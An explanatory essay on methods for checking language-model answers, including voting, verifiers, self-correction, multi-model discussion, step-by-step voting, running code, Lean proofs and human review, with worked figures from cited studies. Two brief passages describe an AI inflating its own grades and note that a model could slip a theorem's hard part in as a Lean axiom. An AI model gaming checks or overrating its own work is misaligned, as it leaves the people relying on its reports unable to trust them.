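### Taking a vote

Software picks each token according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different reasoning chains and answers. In majority voting, the user samples several chains, ignores their steps and takes the most common final answer.

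Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote over five independent samples gives the right answer if at least three samples are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three and exactly four of the samples, respectively, can be right. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.32. With 101 samples, the two results become about 98% and 2%. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong.

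When a problem has more than two possible answers, voting can work even if most chains are wrong, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If 40% of a model's chains for the duck-egg problem end in 18 and no other answer gets more than 15%, a vote over many chains will pick 18. But if a distractor leads half of the chains to 14, the vote will pick 14.

A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether taking a majority vote over several of its answers will help. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of a set of two-option questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so its average is 60%. A vote over five answers raises the 90% to 99% but lowers the 30% to 16%, and the average falls to 58%. In practice, a model's runs on a METR task usually all succeed or all fail, and a vote can't change the result when every run fails in the same way.

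### Letting a verifier choose

Voting discards a right answer that only one chain reached, but a verifier, a model or program that judges answers, could select it. If each of five samples has a 40% chance of being right, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A perfect verifier would therefore raise accuracy from 40% to 92%, while a two-way vote on the same questions lowers it to 32%.

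Trained verifiers are far from perfect, and their mistakes matter more on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If 40 of every 100 solutions are right, it accepts 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 75% of what it accepts is right. If only five are right, it accepts an average of 4.5 right ones and 19 wrong ones, so only 19% of what it accepts is right. Drawing more samples also gives the model more chances to produce a wrong solution that the verifier accepts.

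A program can be a much better verifier when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 such problems, most of them unsolved. For some problems, the answer is an object, such as a grid of numbers, that must have certain properties, and a program tests every property. For others, the object must beat a published record, and a program measures it. Most leading models scored under 10%, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three results that solved an open problem or improved on the best published answer.

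Checks on formulas are less conclusive. Many of the problems ask for an exact formula for a number known only as a long decimal, and the program accepts a formula that agrees with up to 20 digits. A match is strong evidence but not a proof. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with a whole number to 12 decimal places but isn't one. The prompt gives at most five significant figures, to make it harder for a model to fit a formula to the digits. Wang, Motwani and colleagues treat a matching formula as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it.

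### Asking a model to check itself

The simplest check is to ask the model to look for mistakes in its answer. Huang and colleagues raised doubts about this in 2023. According to the summary in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), they found that a model gives poor feedback on its own work when it isn't told whether its answer was right.

Some tests make self-correction look better than it is by asking for a revision only when the answer is wrong, so the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a request to check its work leads it to correct 30% of its wrong answers and change 10% of its right ones to wrong ones. It gains six right answers and loses eight, so its score drops to 78.

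Tsui tested whether models leave errors uncorrected because they can't recognise them. The test puts the same error in one of two places. After the question "What is 1 + 1?", the false answer 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

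A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the earlier error is its own rather than a user's. If it does so 80% of the time after a user's error but only 20% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, on material ranging from trivial questions to competition mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

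The test varies both who made the error and whether a response is expected. A model's own reply can naturally stop after "The answer is 3", whereas a user's message always calls for a response. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate these two influences. Adding "Wait" after the error, which forces the model to continue, cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. But every question in the test starts from a wrong answer, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

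Training data seems to explain much of the blind spot. Tsui examined datasets used to train models without long reasoning, and in most of them the typical example contains no words of correction such as "wait" or "hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning chains written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

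Models were much worse at correcting their own mistakes. When Tsui presented these mistakes as a user's work, models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Inserted errors may be easier to notice because they don't come from the model's own misunderstanding. So the 64.5% figure doesn't show how many of its ordinary mistakes a model would fix if a user asked it to check.

The reliability of self-checking still depends heavily on the model. On the 2026 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 graded its own work accurately, though that work contained few errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored its own about 12 points too high. A model that overrates its work by this much would approve many of its own mistakes.

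### Discussion among several models

Several models can also check one another. Typically, each model answers separately, reads the others' answers and may revise its own. Another model then writes the conclusion. Tsui suggests this could reduce the blind spot, because each model receives the others' errors as outside text.

Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentAudit*, examined 3,600 discussions of medical questions by six such systems. They report that a correct minority gave way to a wrong majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the system, and persuaded the majority in at most 2.3%.

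The first of these results is almost certainly mislabeled. The table compares it with the plain error rate of ColaCare, one of the systems, on each set of questions.

| Questions | Wrong final answers (%) | "Correct minority gave way" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| PubMedQA | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| PathVQA | 27.8 | 23.0 |
| VQA-RAD | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| SLAKE | 11.5 | 11.0 |

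The columns nearly match, as they do for most of the other systems. If the label were accurate, at least one model on the panel would have had the right answer in nearly every case the system got wrong, including the very hard MedXpertQA questions. It seems more likely that the category included most cases where the majority was wrong, whether or not any model disagreed. Even if the label is accurate, the 24% is too low, because the average includes a question set with zeros in every category. Without that set, it would be 29%.

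Two human annotators also sorted the failures by cause, and their results are easier to believe. They attributed 5.9% of failures to the suppression of a correct minority and 19.7% to a false belief that the models shared. Shared beliefs are unsurprising because every model answering a text question was a copy of DeepSeek-V3.2, and assigning the copies different roles, such as cardiologist and neurologist, doesn't give them different medical knowledge.

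In 68.6% of the successful cases, every model had the right answer before the discussion began, so the discussion could not have improved the answer. It did help the models address their disagreements, with the share of important conflicts left unaddressed falling from 66.1% at the end of the first round to 31.0% at the end of the third. But in four of the six systems, an automated judge found that more than 40% of the key facts in the first proposals were missing from the conclusion. Gu and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which a simple majority vote accounted for most of the benefit of debate, so a user would need to compare discussion with a majority vote before choosing it.

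### Voting on every step

On long tasks, a vote on the final answer is of little use, because nearly every attempt contains a mistake somewhere. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, voted on each step instead. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, using the small model GPT-4.1-mini:

1. A prompt gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It contains no other history.
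2. The model returns one move and the position that results.
3. Software discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long replies were more often wrong, and both faults tended to accompany confused reasoning.
4. The software keeps asking until one reply has three more votes than any other, then carries out that move and starts on the next.

If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right move is

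1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each reply is correct with probability p = 0.999, accepting a move once it leads by three votes gives a wrong move about once in a billion steps. The p^n formula for compounding errors then gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle, compared with almost no chance using a single reply per step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more votes per step.

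Voting on small steps also costs far less than voting on long stretches. If each reply had to contain 10,000 moves, with the same accuracy per move, fully correct replies would be so rare that the cost would be more than 10,000 times as high.

The method worked partly because GPT-4.1-mini's errors rarely coincided. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times. Even so, one step of the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

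In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where errors do coincide. In Checker Jumping, which swaps two rows of checkers, o4-mini hardly ever made a mistake on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. More voting makes an error on such a step more likely. If the right move comes up 40% of the time, then by Meyerson's formula voting picks it 23% of the time when the winning move must lead by three votes, and 2% when it must lead by ten. Each step starts from the position it receives, so later steps don't correct the mistake.

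Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model slightly more context. When the replies for a step differ, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from a recent one, and the software takes a vote among the moves these sequences give for the disputed step. Looking ahead can expose a move that leads to a dead end. The puzzle with 13 checkers on each side takes 195 moves, and o4-mini never finished it with votes on isolated steps but finished it 76% of the time with this method. The method still accepts any move on which all the initial replies agree, so it can't catch a unanimous error. Different steps were hard for different models, which suggests that a vote among several models would work better than a vote among copies of one.

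All of this depends on knowing in advance how to divide the task. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined a step as one move, and the position of the disks provides all the information needed to choose the next move. Someone diagnosing a patient or looking for a proof has no such list of steps, and may need a detail from much earlier that nobody recognized as important at the time. Meyerson and colleagues describe promising early tests in which models divided large multiplications into steps by themselves, but multiplication also has a well-known method.

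### Running code

Running code avoids the mistakes a model would make carrying out many steps itself, as with the Tower of Hanoi, but the computer can't check whether the program describes the right problem. If Janet sells two small eggs along with the rest, a program that wrongly subtracts them, calculating (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2, will return 14 every time instead of 18.

In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested whether code makes a model more robust. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 1,000 GSM8K problems, and versions of them with new names and numbers, in three ways: with written reasoning, with a single program, and with a series of short programs whose results it could see. A problem "broke" if the model solved the original but not the new version. All figures are percentages.

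| Method | Original problems | New versions | Broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9 | 96.6 | 1.8 |
| One program | 97.2 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
| Series of programs | 96.4 | 95.0 | 2.5 |

Kutakh suggests that the programs did worse because they carry out any misunderstanding of the problem exactly as written, while a model reasoning in words has more chance to recover. In one example that fits this explanation well, Mike writes to three people, each of whom gets two five-page letters a week, and a page takes him six minutes, so he spends three hours a week writing. The series of programs answered six hours in all eight attempts at the original problem, apparently because it also counted the letters he receives.

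The overall result is too weak to show that code reduces robustness. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and a single ambiguous problem accounts for much of the gap. In that problem, Allan buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", where "the number of cannolis" could mean the 40 he has, the 60 he buys or the total of 100. The programs failed on nine of the 11 new versions of this problem in the sample, and written reasoning failed on two. Without these versions, written reasoning's lead over a single program would shrink from 13 broken problems to about six.

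The single-program method also required the model to write code immediately, and a model that reasons first might do better. Older results that Kutakh cites suggest that the benefit of writing programs depends on how the problem is changed. With larger numbers, accuracy dropped by about 14% for models that wrote programs and about 70% for models that reasoned in words. With irrelevant information, accuracy dropped more for the models that wrote programs (41% to 44%) than for those that reasoned in words (32% to 39%).

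### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal proof extends exact checking from calculations to whole arguments. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small part of it, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from those axioms, barring a fault in the kernel. The kernel applies the same test whether a person or a model wrote the proof, however confident the author sounds.

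Checking proofs in Lean would be a strong defence against the failures that informal proofs allow. If someone had correctly translated the false research statements in BrokenArXiv into Lean, its kernel would have rejected all of GPT-5.4's supposed proofs of them.

But the kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim. It would accept a proof that (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2 = 14, which is true but doesn't answer the question about Janet's eggs. Definitions can cause subtler mismatches. For the natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a statement copied from a textbook can change its meaning. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. A model could also add the difficult part of a theorem as an axiom, so the reader also needs to check Lean's list of the axioms the proof used.

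A person therefore still has to read the statement, its definitions and its axioms, although this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. The difference matters when models produce many proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* together with 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). Mathematicians have to check those results line by line. If each took a week, checking 100 would take one person about two years.

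Formalising a result is also slow when Lean lacks ready-made definitions for the subject. Wang, Motwani and colleagues chose problems that a short program can check, partly because formal proof and expert review are hard to scale.

### People as checkers

When no program can check an answer, the user usually has to. Futurism describes a series of experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the University of Pennsylvania studied how well people do this. Participants answered reasoning and knowledge questions and could consult ChatGPT, which more than half did. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong.

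These participants rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, but not by enough to make them useful checkers of a good model. Someone who rejects a right answer ends up with a wrong one. Someone who rejects a wrong answer ends up with a right one at best. If a model is right a share a of the time, the accuracy of a person who follows it at these rates is therefore at most

0.927a + 0.202(1 − a).

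For a model that is right 90% of the time, this gives 85% accuracy, which is worse than accepting every answer. The person can improve on the model only if it is right less than about 73% of the time. The rates would probably change with the model's quality, since people who see it fail often may trust it less.

The experiment also doesn't show how well people check answers when checking is their job, because its participants wanted help with a question. The olympiad graders were experts with a marking scheme, while the participants had less to judge answers by. According to Shaw, people who adopted the chatbot's answers became more confident in them. If people worked out their own answer before looking at the model's, they could compare the two. When that takes too long, they can check the model's result another way. Janet's 18 dollars, for example, correspond to nine eggs sold at 2 dollars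 each, which with the three eaten and four baked make 16.

### What the checks cost

The checks differ in cost and in what they need in order to work at all.

| Check | Main cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One full answer per sample | Right answers more common than any one wrong answer |
| Trained verifier | Several answers, and a judgement of each | A verifier that wrong answers rarely fool |
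| Self-check | One more reply | A model that can recognise its own mistakes |
| Discussion | Several models over several rounds | Models that make different mistakes |
| Vote on every step | At least three replies per step in the Hanoi test | A known way to divide the task |
| Running code | Little, for short calculations | A correct description of the problem |
| Formal proof | Translation into formal language | Precise definitions, and a reader for the statement |
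| Human review | Paid time, often an expert's | Knowledge independent of the model's answer |

In mathematics and programming, a user can combine simple checks with exact ones, for example by sampling many answers and using a program to reject the wrong ones. But code that passes every test can still fail in cases nobody thought to test.

History, law, policy and much of medicine have no equivalent of Lean. A program can confirm that a cited court case exists, that a quotation matches its source or that a drug dose was calculated correctly. Models do invent references, so these checks are worth running, but they can't show that the case supports the argument or that the drug suits the patient. Voting is also harder to apply. Two essays almost never match word for word, so another language model usually has to judge whether they reach the same conclusion.

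Comparing several answers to such a question can still help the user see where to look more closely, because if the answers contradict one another, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the model is right, since every copy may have the same gap in its knowledge, as happened in the medical discussions.
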